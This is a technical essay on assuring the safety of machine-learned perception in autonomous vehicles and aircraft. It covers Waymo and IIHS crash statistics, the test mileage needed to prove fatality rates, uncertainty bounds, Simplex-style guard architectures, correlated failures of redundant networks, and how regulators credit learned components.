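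These examples are limited evidence about ordinary driving, because someone has to search for the altered images and random camera noise would hardly ever produce them. They are direct evidence of a security problem. For safety, they show that an assessor can't assume a network that is right about one image will be right about every image that looks the same. Engineers have to measure how often natural changes such as rain cause errors.

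Assessors also worry about rare situations. In San Francisco in 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. They argue that such cases don't become scarcer as engineers deal with more of them, because the distribution has a "fat tail".

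Suppose a car meets a rare situation once every 10,000 miles. If there are 100 kinds of rare situation, each occurring once per million miles, a fleet that drives 271 million miles will meet each kind about 271 times, and engineers can deal with all of them. If there are a million kinds, each occurring once in 10 billion miles, the same fleet will have about 27,000 rare encounters but see fewer than 3% of the kinds. Even if engineers fix every problem they find, at least 97% of future rare encounters will be of kinds the fleet has not met.

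This is a strong objection to the idea that a developer can make a car safe by collecting and fixing hard cases, but a weaker one to measuring safety on the road. A fleet encounters rare situations as often as they really occur, and its record includes the resulting crashes whether or not anyone foresaw them. The record misses only situations too rare to have happened yet, and it understates the risk from those that will become more common. It also gives a poor estimate of events that affect many cars at once, like the San Francisco power cut, because thousands of cars caught in one event are not thousands of independent observations.

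### No conventional replacement, and drivers nobody understands

Supporters of learned perception reply that sceptics are comparing it with an alternative that doesn't exist, because no conventional software can reliably tell a pedestrian from a bin. Conventional software does exist for some perception tasks, such as detecting lane markings, but Bloomfield and Rushby admit that it may also be hard to verify. This suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the task and would remain even if engineers wrote all the code by hand.

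This reply shows that no better component is available, but it is no evidence that the learned one is good enough. A company can also change the task. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an automated shuttle bus, which would not need sophisticated perception if it ran on an isolated track instead of the road.

On ordinary streets, the realistic alternative to a self-driving car is a human driver, whose brain nobody can inspect for faults either. Licensing authorities give people a short test and then rely on their driving record. If that is good enough for people, it seems inconsistent to insist that assessors understand the design of a machine with a better record.

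The comparison with people is relevant only where human performance is the standard, so it does little to support systems that must meet the aviation limit. Fleets also differ from human drivers in how far a fault can spread. A driver's bad habit affects one car, while a flaw in driving software can affect every car that runs it, or roughly 3,000 cars at Waymo, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. A single update can correct the flaw in all of them, which no licensing authority can do with people, but it may also introduce a new flaw just as widely.

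### The driverless record

The best reply to the sceptic is a long record on public roads. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. For pedestrians injured in crashes, the reduction is 93%. In September 2026, Waymo first expressed its results as a number of crashes avoided (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). The 841 in that headline are crashes with injuries, not injured people.

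*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report even trivial bumps, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. On this basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers (95% confidence interval 60 to 75%) and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers.

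The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference. The table shows Waymo's rate of crashes with any injury, per million miles, alongside the human rates that Waymo and the IIHS researchers used. The last column compares Waymo's count with the IIHS benchmark.

| City | Waymo cars | Humans, per Waymo | Reduction | Humans, per IIHS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 1.33 | 58% |
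| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 1.27 | 47% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 1.73 | 50% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 1.42 | 63% |

The two human rates for San Francisco differ by a factor of more than five. Waymo adds an estimate of injury crashes not reported to the police and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The IIHS researchers used police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland. The last column is deliberately unfair to Waymo, because it counts minor injuries that a human driver might never have reported. Even so, Waymo's rate is at most about half the human rate in every city, so the choice of benchmark can't account for all of Waymo's advantage.

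The comparison also favors Waymo in other ways. Nearly half of its police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty car, so nobody inside could be hurt. Empty cars can't be the whole explanation, since crashes that set off an airbag, which can happen in an empty car too, were also down by 82% in Waymo's figures. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that crashing less often than people does not make a car "safe". Their results also don't cover freeways or Waymo's competitors, which don't publish their mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president accepted that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but said that federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

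Waymo's record also reflects the whole service, including the operating area, the other sensors and the remote staff, so it can't show how often the perception network errs. It combines many versions of the software too. Waymo has had about three serious crashes in 271 million miles. At that rate, a new version would be expected to have about 0.1 serious crashes in 10 million miles. A version ten times as dangerous would still have a one in three chance of causing none over that distance. Waymo says that the record can't establish whether its cars are safe enough, and leaves that judgement to the safety case it completes before each release.

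### Deaths

Crashes with injuries are common enough to count, but deaths are not. If people cause 10 deaths per billion miles, the chance that an equally dangerous fleet drives $m$ miles without a death is $e^{-m/10^8}$. This falls to 5% at

$$m = -\ln(0.05) \times 10^8 \approx 300 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet therefore must drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than human drivers. A stricter target requires proportionally more miles. The last column uses Waymo's recent pace of about 16 million miles a month, based on the 127 million miles that The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* reported for the previous September.

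| Target | Deaths per billion miles | Miles without a death | Time at Waymo's recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| As safe as people | 10 | 300 million | 1.6 years |
| 10 times safer | 1 | 3 billion | 16 years |
| 100 times safer | 0.1 | 30 billion | 160 years |
| 1,000 times safer | 0.01 | 300 billion | 1,600 years |

A growing fleet would take less time, but no plausible growth would make the last row practical. The sceptic's first premise holds for a car that must be 1,000 times safer than a human driver, but not for one that must only match human drivers.

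A good fleet can easily fail the 300-million-mile test. A fleet five times safer than human drivers would have a 45% chance of at least one death in that distance. After one death, it would need 474 million miles in total to show that it was safer, and after two, 630 million. Koopman told The New Republic that Waymo would have to drive a billion miles before anyone knows how fatalities turn out. That figure is reasonable, because human drivers would cause about 10 deaths over that distance, and a fleet could have up to four and still show that it was safer.

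Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. It counts them among its roughly three crashes with serious injury or death; human drivers would have had about 58. The number of fatal crashes is therefore probably between zero and three, although Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report. In the IIHS data, people driving on similar streets were involved in 22 fatal crashes per billion miles, or about six over Waymo's distance. By that benchmark, zero or one fatal crash would be good evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers, but two or three would not.

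The public dispute is partly about which of these outcomes matters. In January 2026, Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was still open and that there were better ways to prevent fatal crashes. The Argument replied to such doubts by putting Waymo's rate of serious injuries at about a tenth of the human rate. Both positions are defensible if one is about deaths and the other about injuries. An Impact NYC report claimed that Waymo's cars had a higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's existing taxis and hired cars. Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, calls this wrong. The claim conflicts with Waymo's figures, but there were only about three such crashes, so a different definition of "serious" could change the rate severalfold.

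### Whether the uncertainty figure deserves more trust

A car's perception need not always be right if the car can reliably estimate when it might be wrong. But a probability that comes from the network itself, or from disagreement within an ensemble, has the same weaknesses as the label. A small change to the image can produce a wrong label with high confidence, and nobody can inspect the network to rule this out. A sceptic therefore has no more reason to trust an estimate that an object has a 0.1% chance of being a person than to trust the label "bin".

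An external bound on a network's error rate, such as an uncertainty wrapper's, comes from counting errors, so assessors don't need to understand the network. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that direct testing may be feasible for modest targets such as one failure in 1,000, if it meets demanding conditions. The test cases must be a random sample of real use, the test must reproduce real surroundings, the labels must be correct, and the future must resemble the past. They add that the number of tests becomes astronomical once failures occur, but this is true only when the target failure rate is very low. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases if there are no errors and about 4,700 if there is one.

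So the sceptic's objection doesn't apply to the bound when it is no stronger than the count supports, the software hasn't changed since the test, and trustworthy instruments measure the conditions the bound depends on. For example, a car can use satellite positioning to detect that it has left the tested district, without relying on the camera network. But if the wrapper needs a second network to recognise fog before it can choose the right bound, the objection applies to that second network.

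The bound also fails if its assumptions do. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* cites the economist Sheila Dow, who argues that a probability is measurable only if one knows both the possible outcomes and the structure that produces them. A confidence interval covers the luck of the sample but not doubt about that structure. Suppose engineers have a bound of 0.1%, but an assessor sees a 1% chance that the present situation is unlike the tests, in which case the output might be wrong 20% of the time. The error probability is then

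$$0.99 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 20\% \approx 0.3\%$$

Two thirds of that comes from doubt about the assumptions. Even a million more test cases of the same kind would leave it above 0.2%. To lower it further, the engineers would need evidence that the tests resemble the roads where the car will drive.

Rejecting uncertain outputs does not reduce the amount of testing either. Suppose a detector is wrong in 1% of outputs and its uncertainty estimate flags 99% of those errors, leaving one output in 10,000 wrong and unflagged. To show that it flags 99%, engineers need about 300 errors, all of them flagged, and must run about 30,000 outputs to find them. Testing directly for unflagged errors would also take about 30,000 outputs to show a rate of one in 10,000. Engineers could find errors faster by choosing difficult scenes, but those would not be a random sample of real driving. Uncertainty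 estimates can make the system safer, but the evidence needed still depends on how low a failure rate the engineers claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest also gathering evidence while the car drives. The perception system would use its model of the surroundings to predict what the sensors should detect next, then compare the prediction with the actual readings. A large difference indicates that the model is wrong, without anyone having to label the scene. If a vehicle ahead suddenly vanishes, for example, the system could infer that something it hasn't recognised, such as a white truck against pale clouds, is blocking the view. An overlooked person should cause a mismatch if the system predicts raw sensor readings, but not if it predicts only the list of recognised objects, because that person was never on the list. They regard assured perception of this kind as a long-term research goal.

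Understating the chance that a person is present is more dangerous than overstating it, so a designer can treat high and low estimates differently. The car can act on a high estimate with little proof, as long as needless braking stays tolerable. But if an estimate is lower than the tests support, the designer should replace it with the lowest figure they do support. After 3,000 error-free cases, for example, the car would treat an estimate of 0.001% as 0.1%.

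## Guards that limit how much depends on the learned component

A few thousand error-free cases can support a claim of one error in 1,000, but cars and aircraft need far lower rates of dangerous failure. Designers can make up much of the difference with a guard, a component that overrides the main system when it is about to do something dangerous. An accident then happens only if the main system creates a danger and the guard fails to stop it.

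### Dividing the burden

Suppose the target is at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Without a guard, engineers would need about 30 million failure-free hours to show this with 95% confidence. Now add a guard that fails once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the main system would cause an accident if nothing stopped it. The main system may then make one demand every 10,000 hours:

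$$\frac{1}{10{,}000\text{ h}} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000\text{ h}}$$

About 30,000 hours without a demand can support that rate. Ten cars driving day and night would need a little over four months.

Engineers also need evidence that the guard works. To show by testing that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands, they need about 3,000 demands with no failure. If the main system produces one demand every 10,000 hours, waiting for 3,000 will take 30 million hours, which is the testing they were trying to avoid. The guard reduces testing only if they can stage realistic demands, for example on a test track, or can understand its design well enough to trust it.

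The multiplication also assumes that the guard performs equally well whatever kind of danger the main system creates. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate guard, and found that improving the controller could make the guard less effective. Sometimes extra training made the car less safe even though it made the controller safer. In an invented example, the controller makes 100 demands on the guard over some distance, and the guard misses one. Retraining removes 60 demands, all of which the guard would have caught, and introduces five new ones, two of which it misses. The controller now makes only 45 demands over the same distance, but the car has three accidents instead of one. Engineers who retrain the controller therefore can't assume that the guard's old test result still holds.

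Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, get round this with a guard so simple that it may have no dangerous faults at all. They call such a guard "possibly perfect". The assessor estimates the probability $p_B$ that it does contain a fault, and assumes that a faulty guard fails every time it matters. If $p_A$ is the probability that the main system fails on a given occasion, then

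$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

This product is valid because the guard either has a fault or doesn't, however difficult the situation on the road is. Retraining the main system changes $p_A$ but not $p_B$. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues likewise use the simple product only for a guard of this kind and reject it for two ordinary channels.

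The idea came from Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many to claim it was free of faults, so it had to meet a target of one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Either system can shut down the reactor.

An assessor who is unsure of both figures can still underestimate the risk by multiplying them. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the main system makes one demand on the guard every 10,000 hours and that the guard has a one in 1,000 chance of a fault. The other 10% covers the possibility that the company did careless work and both figures are ten times worse. The average risk is then about one accident in 900,000 hours, eleven times the target. Multiplying the two average figures would understate this risk by a factor of three. Littlewood and Rushby treat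 this dependence between an assessor's beliefs as a separate step in the calculation.

### What the guard can see

A guard is easiest to trust when it doesn't have to recognise anything. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a geofence, a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system locates the aircraft, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it is about to leave. Engineers can check both systems as they would any other aviation software, however the learned parts behave. They can confine many robots to a "virtual cage" in the same way.

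A car has no such boundary, because the danger depends on where other people are. Several proposed guards check the car's planned movements against explicit rules. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and Nvidia's Safety Force Field, for example, try to keep the car out of unsafe situations, and REDriver checks trajectories against Chinese traffic law. Engineers can verify the rules and the software that applies them. But these guards use the main system's local model, its record of the road and everything on it. If the camera network labels a person as a shadow, the guard will treat the way as clear even though it applies its rules correctly.

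A guard of this kind is still useful because it protects against bad planning. It does not help when perception misses someone, so the 1 in 1,000 figure in the calculation above would be wrong for the failures that most worry an assessor.

Alternatively, the guard can have its own sensor and simple conventional software. In a basic form of automatic emergency braking, for example, a radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and the guard brakes if a collision is close. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers could provide strong assurance for this kind of guard within a narrow setting, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph.

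Such a guard is crude. It can brake for something harmless, or brake hard where slowing down earlier would have been enough, and the braking may cause a rear-end crash. It also covers few hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, and tests by the American Automobile Association in which emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against collisions from the side at junctions. (Those systems met only a voluntary standard, lower than the one the US plans to make compulsory.)

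A guard that recognised people and anticipated their movements could step in earlier and more gently, but it would need learned perception, so the sceptic's objections would apply to it too. Designers therefore have to choose between a guard they can fully assure, whose interventions may be unacceptable, and a more capable one they can't fully assure.

A reasonable argument for crude guards is that a car has only a few emergency responses in the last second, mainly braking or swerving, however many ways there are to get into danger. The guard therefore doesn't need to identify how the danger arose. But it still has to detect the danger in time and choose the right response, and swerving into a lane it can't monitor would be no safer.

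### Combining guards

Bloomfield and Rushby propose combining layers. The table lists their designs roughly from the weakest case for safety to the strongest. "Conventional" means the guard uses no learned components.

| Design | Can the safety case rely on the guard? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | There is none | Everything depends on the learned parts |
| Guard uses the main system's local model | No | It can't see what the main system missed |
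| Guard has its own learned perception | No | Nobody can assure either local model |
| Several perception systems build one local model, which the guard uses | Weakly | They may all miss the same person |
| Conventional guard with its own sensor | Yes | Crude and possibly frequent interventions |
| Conventional guard, plus a guard using the main system's local model | Yes | Objects the main system missed still reach the crude guard |
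| Conventional guard, plus a guard using a local model from several perception systems | Yes | Complex, and rare interventions are still crude |
| As above, with several specialised conventional guards | Yes | Something must select the right one |

A "yes" covers only the hazards that the conventional guard can detect and handle. A geofence may cover every hazard that matters, but a guard on a car in town covers far fewer of them.

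The strongest designs resemble the protection of a nuclear power station. An operational control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant drifts towards a limit, a limitation system brings it back without stopping it. If that fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system. The limitation system makes emergency shutdowns rarer, which matters because they are expensive and disruptive.

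In a car, a learned safety layer can sit between the main system and the emergency braking guard. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, the main system detects a cardboard box ahead and prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard can't distinguish a box from a block of concrete, so it would brake hard. A safety layer that treats the box as a possible hazard can change lanes well before the guard would brake.

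The middle layer doesn't need strong assurance, because the safety case relies on it only to make emergency braking rare enough to tolerate. Suppose the main system alone would trigger the guard once every 100 hours. If the middle layer handles 99% of those cases, the guard acts once every 10,000 hours. Engineers can measure that combined rate directly, without arguing that the two learned layers fail independently. Similarly, if a car slows down when its camera network reports high uncertainty, and this prevents dangerous situations, the measured rate of guard activations falls. Engineers can count this reduction in the safety case without assuming that any single probability was right.

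The number of guard interventions only approximates the number of demands. False alarms inflate the count, which does not weaken the argument. But the count omits dangers that the guard failed to detect, so engineers also have to search the recordings for near misses.

Guards can be less crude if each is specialised for a narrow setting, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a "micro-ODD". For dense traffic, they suggest radar with emergency braking. For highways, they suggest a guard that uses conventional image processing on cameras that look further ahead, and slows the car instead of stopping it. Running all the guards at once might cause too many false alarms, so a selector switches on the one that fits the setting. The selector's errors add to the guard's. If the selector picks the wrong guard once in 1,000 demands, the wrong guard never helps, and the right guard fails once in 1,000, the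 combination fails about once in 500. Bloomfield and Rushby think that telling a highway from a city street is simple enough to assure, possibly even with a learned component. That seems plausible for the type of road, which a map can confirm, but less so for something like the onset of fog.

### Why the main system must anticipate its guard

A guard can ruin availability even if both it and the main system work exactly as designed. Suppose a guard brakes at 7.5 m/s² as soon as the distance to an obstacle falls to the stopping distance at that rate plus 2 metres. The main system approaches a queue of traffic, braking gently at 4 m/s², and plans to stop 1 metre behind the last car. At a speed $v$ in metres per second, the guard stays out of the way only while

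$$\frac{v^2}{8} + 1 > \frac{v^2}{15} + 2$$

The left side is the remaining distance to the last car in the queue, and the right side is the distance at which the guard acts. The condition fails once the car has slowed to about 15 km/h, so the guard triggers an emergency stop at the end of every smooth approach. If the main system planned to stop a little over 2 metres behind the queue instead, the guard would never act.

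The main system therefore has to account for its guard's limits, and sometimes has to give up a safe manoeuvre that would trigger the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers have to design all the layers together. Joint design conflicts somewhat with the reason for having separate layers, since teams that share assumptions can make the same mistakes. A sensible compromise is to tell the main system's designers the guard's limits but keep the two systems' sensors, software and developers separate.

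### A guard for missed obstacles

Simplex is a widely used arrangement of this kind. A high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine, and a simple, verified controller takes over when the machine approaches an unsafe state. Lui Sha introduced the idea for control systems, where both controllers could rely on the same measurements.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, extended the Simplex architecture to perception. Their guard runs a conventional algorithm on laser scans, which separates the ground from obstacles by the angle between neighbouring laser points, since a road is nearly flat and the back of a car is steep. The algorithm does not classify the obstacles. If the guard finds something in the car's way that the learned detector has missed, the guard brakes the car.

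Because the algorithm is plain geometry, Bansal and colleagues could derive how tall an obstacle must be for guaranteed detection at each distance. That gives a distance $D$ within which the car must be able to stop, and so a maximum safe speed:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

Here $a$ is the deceleration and $L$ is the delay before the brakes respond to a detection. In the simulated car, the speed limit was 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h, for obstacles at least 0.75 metres tall. Although the laser had a range of 100 metres, this speed corresponds to a guaranteed stopping distance of only about 21 metres.

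The limit also depends heavily on the braking rate and the delay, which were taken to be 7.5 m/s² and a hundredth of a second. With the same 21 metres, braking at 4 m/s² would lower the limit to 47 km/h. Braking at 7.5 m/s² after a delay of half a second would lower it to 52 km/h. An assessor should check the assumed values as carefully as the proof.

The test results matched the analysis. In 2,400 simulated runs towards a stationary vehicle, a car whose learned detector missed the vehicle did as well as one that braked from the start when it was travelling below the speed limit, but had more collisions above it. Bansal and colleagues also ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public data, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic check passed 7,402. The researchers inspected the remaining 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate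 labels and the other ten to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, leaving no missed obstacles.

The count of 7,565 overstates the evidence because it includes many of the same objects in successive scans. If each scene counts once, 16 scenes without a miss support an upper bound of only 17% on the miss rate, so the argument has to rest on the geometry.

The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. The analysis covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that filter out false alarms, which could in principle filter out a real obstacle. The guard also protects only against missed objects. If a deer jumps out and the learned detector misses it, the guard brakes. Once the detector finds the deer, the guard stops intervening and the main system takes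 over, even if the car then hits the deer. Bansal and colleagues defend this because swerving or braking might cause a worse collision with another vehicle, and the guard can't assess that risk.

### Letting the guard use learned information

Because *Perception Simplex* has no information about where the lanes are, it can stop a car for obstacles that aren't in its way. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the guard and the learned system exchange information to reduce these stops.

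When the guard rejects a plan, it sends the obstacle's position to the main system, which makes a new plan. The guard brakes only if the new plan also fails its check. Since the guard checks every plan before the car carries it out, a bad plan from the learned planner can't weaken the guarantee.

Passing information from the learned system to the guard is riskier than the reverse, and safety standards generally forbid it. The 2026 design nevertheless lets the guard use the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. The guard brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything beyond that. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if the guard uses only learned outputs that neither feed into the obstacle detector nor depend on it. They exclude outputs that feed into the detector because one error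 there could disable both the detector and its guard.

They tested this part in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a parked obstacle, no other traffic and clear daylight. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the learned system's driving on an empty road and replayed it with the obstacle present. They ran each design ten times in each situation.

| Design | Obstacle in lane: collided | Obstacle in lane: finished | Obstacle in next lane: finished | Average time when finished |
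|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, guard uses lanes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

There were no collisions with the obstacle in the next lane. Lane information raised the number of finished runs from one to seven out of ten, a difference that chance alone would produce in only about one in 50 such comparisons. But the other three runs ended in a needless stop, and the seven finished runs took over 40% longer than runs with no guard. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither guarded design could finish because the test ended once the car stopped.

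The CARLA driving system couldn't accept requests for a new plan, so Bansal and colleagues tested the replanning part separately in the nuPlan simulator. In 29 of 39 runs with an undetected obstacle in its lane, the car finished the run by changing lanes before it reached the braking zone. They have not yet tested both parts together.

The proof assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane estimates. Relying on lane estimates weakens the guard when they are wrong, though Bansal and colleagues argue that nothing is lost because a car with wrong lane estimates is already in danger, as a car with broken brakes would be. In their own comparison, the detector misses an obstacle, the lane estimate is also wrong, and each error has a 50% chance of passing to the next stage. The chance of an unsafe result is then 75% with no guard, 50% with *Perception Simplex* and 62.5% with *Synergistic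 Simplex*, which might place the obstacle in the wrong lane and ignore it.

How much this matters depends on how often the two errors occur together. In the proof, "independent" means only that neither output feeds into the other. In the tested system, both outputs come from the same cameras and laser scanner, so low sun or heavy rain could make both wrong at once. An assessor would want to know how often that happens in such conditions before giving up the simpler guard.

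### Two learned channels

Some designers would like to do without a conventional guard and run two different learned perception systems side by side. If each misses a danger once in 10,000 cases, and their misses are independent, both miss it once in 100 million. If the systems share just 1% of their failures, both miss it about once in a million, which is a hundred times worse. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general form for two equally reliable channels:

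$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \rho p + p^2$$

Here $p$ is the failure probability of each channel and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. When $\rho$ is much larger than $p$, the $p^2$ term that makes redundancy attractive hardly matters, and making the channels more reliable reduces the probability that both fail only in proportion to $p$.

Two channels can fail together even if they have no flaw in common, because some situations are harder than others for both. Suppose that 1% of scenes are hard, that each channel fails in 1% of the hard scenes, and that neither fails in an easy one. Each channel then fails in one scene in 10,000. If their failures within the hard scenes are independent, both fail in one scene in a million, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent across all scenes. Littlewood and Rushby describe this variation in difficulty as the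 main insight from models of duplicated software. Experiments had already shown that the failures of separately written programs are not independent.

They also think people have taken this too far. Airbus has used diverse software in its flight controls for decades, apparently without a critical failure in those systems. The experiments also found large benefits on average, but nobody can calculate the benefit for a particular pair of programs.

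The measurements so far are discouraging for perception networks. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs. The correlation between the two networks' errors was 0.71 to 0.74 when they learned from the same images and 0.57 to 0.66 when they learned from separate images. Changing the network's design or its random starting point made almost no difference.

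In the letters test with everything different, each network was wrong about 10% of the time. Independent networks would both be wrong on 1.1% of images, but a correlation of 0.58 raises that to 6.5%. (Some of these are cases where the two networks give different wrong answers, so a system that compared them could still notice a problem.)

The two networks' errors overlapped most when the networks were most confident. The correlation between their errors was 1.0 on the eighth of the letters where they were jointly most certain, and about 0.3 on the eighth where they were least certain. A few mislabelled images could explain some of this, since two good networks would both "fail" on them. Still, the result suggests that stated uncertainty is a poor way to find the mistakes a second network won't catch.

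Gottschalk and colleagues used training to reduce the correlation to zero on average, but the individual networks got worse. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, as a simple stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but not well enough to achieve the promised reduction in testing. These were small networks on simple images, and a camera and a radar differ far more than two views of a digit. The results show that designers can't assume independence, but they can't be used to estimate the correlation in a real car.

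Different software also can't help if the sensor fails. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) simulated camera faults and found that condensation and ice severely affected every object detector tested. Two detectors that used a pair of cameras did badly when only one camera failed. Adding a different type of sensor avoids this problem, but hard scenes remain hard to interpret, and the software that merges the two sensors' data can introduce errors. In the Tempe crash, the pedestrian's label kept changing partly because the system switched between radar and laser readings.

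Engineers also cannot easily prove that failures are independent. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly. For a joint failure rate of one in 100 million, that is roughly 300 million labelled cases. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that strong claims of independence are infeasible, but they think engineers can justify modest ones and detect signs that two channels fail together.

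Each added channel also brings its own false alarms. Suppose three independent channels each miss 1% of dangers and raise a false alarm in 1% of harmless scenes. A car that brakes when any one of them reports a danger misses one danger in a million but brakes needlessly in about 3% of harmless scenes. If it brakes only when at least two report a danger, the miss and false-alarm rates are both about 0.03%. If the channels' errors were correlated, the miss rate would be higher under either rule.

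A second learned channel is therefore more useful as the middle layer above a conventional guard than as a replacement for one. There it can use a different sensor and react early, and engineers can measure how much it reduces emergency braking. If its failures overlap heavily with the main system's, the guard will act more often and the car will be less available. The safety case will still hold for the hazards the guard covers, as long as the measured rate of demands on the guard stays within its limit.

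## How much credit safety cases now give learned components

A safety case for a guarded system has to state how often the system will need its guard, which depends on the learned component's assumed reliability. Suppose a camera network guides an aircraft towards a runway, and wrong guidance may go uncorrected on at most one approach in a million. If the network gets no assurance credit, it could be wrong on every approach, so the guard may fail on at most one approach in a million. If the network is credited with at most one bad approach in 1,000, the guard may fail once in every 1,000 times it is needed, provided it is simple enough for the two figures to be multiplied. With full credit, the network meets the target by itself and needs no guard.

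### "Safe use of AI" or "safe AI"

Bloomfield and Rushby describe this range and place themselves near the no-credit end. They compare learned components to the bought-in software of uncertain origin that companies have long used in critical systems. Assessors couldn't inspect how that software was made either, so they relied on the system around it.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, a paper for an October 2025 workshop, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) present a choice between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI". They argue that as learned parts take over more of a system, developers put more effort into making those parts trustworthy, and that this effort gives little credible assurance. They want regulators to judge the deployed system instead of the model, and to require external monitoring and fail-safe design where the risk is high.

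The main attraction of giving a network no credit is that the safety case doesn't depend on it, so the case holds even if engineers are wrong about the network. A biased test set or a bad retraining run may still make the guard act more often, and the company may have to withdraw the product because it keeps stopping.

The argument for giving learned components credit starts with hazards that no conventional guard covers. A car in town relies on its camera network to recognise pedestrians, whatever its safety case assumes. A safety case that gives the network no credit must either rule out driving in town or leave that reliance unstated. If the case instead states a figure for the credit it gives, someone at least has to produce evidence for it. A no-credit case also gives no way to tell a good network from a useless one. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*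 (2026), a consultancy's report for the UK nuclear regulator, notes that if a system is safe whatever its AI component outputs, it would be just as safe with a random number generator in that component's place. Showing that the component is worth having therefore takes separate evidence.

The two sides are closest at modest failure rates such as one in 1,000, where testing is feasible and ignoring the results would waste good evidence. Neither side can rely on testing to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion. In practice, they disagree about the rates in between, and about whether a well-documented training process can justify more credit than the tests alone.

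### What regulators and standards accept

Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down through B, C and D as the consequences become less serious. Bloomfield and Rushby associate level C with a failure rate of very roughly one in a million, and level D with very roughly one in 1,000. The table compares five sectors.

| Sector | Main documents | Criticality allowed for the learned part | Do runtime monitors count? | Does stated uncertainty count? |
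|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | Guidance (2024), proposed rules (2025), wider draft guidance (2026) | Level C at most, initially | Under study | Not by itself |
| Aviation, US | Agreements for individual products | Level D in the pilot case | Decided case by case | Confidence is one of six properties to specify |
| Road vehicles | UL 4600 (2020), ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), UN rules (2026) | No separate ceiling | Yes, if justified | Yes, if justified |
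| Nuclear, UK | Advice to the regulator (2026) | Depends on autonomy and consequences | Mainly monitors that limit outputs | No |
| Unmanned aircraft | ASTM F3269 (2017, revised 2021) | Depends on the guard | Yes, they carry the argument | Not needed |

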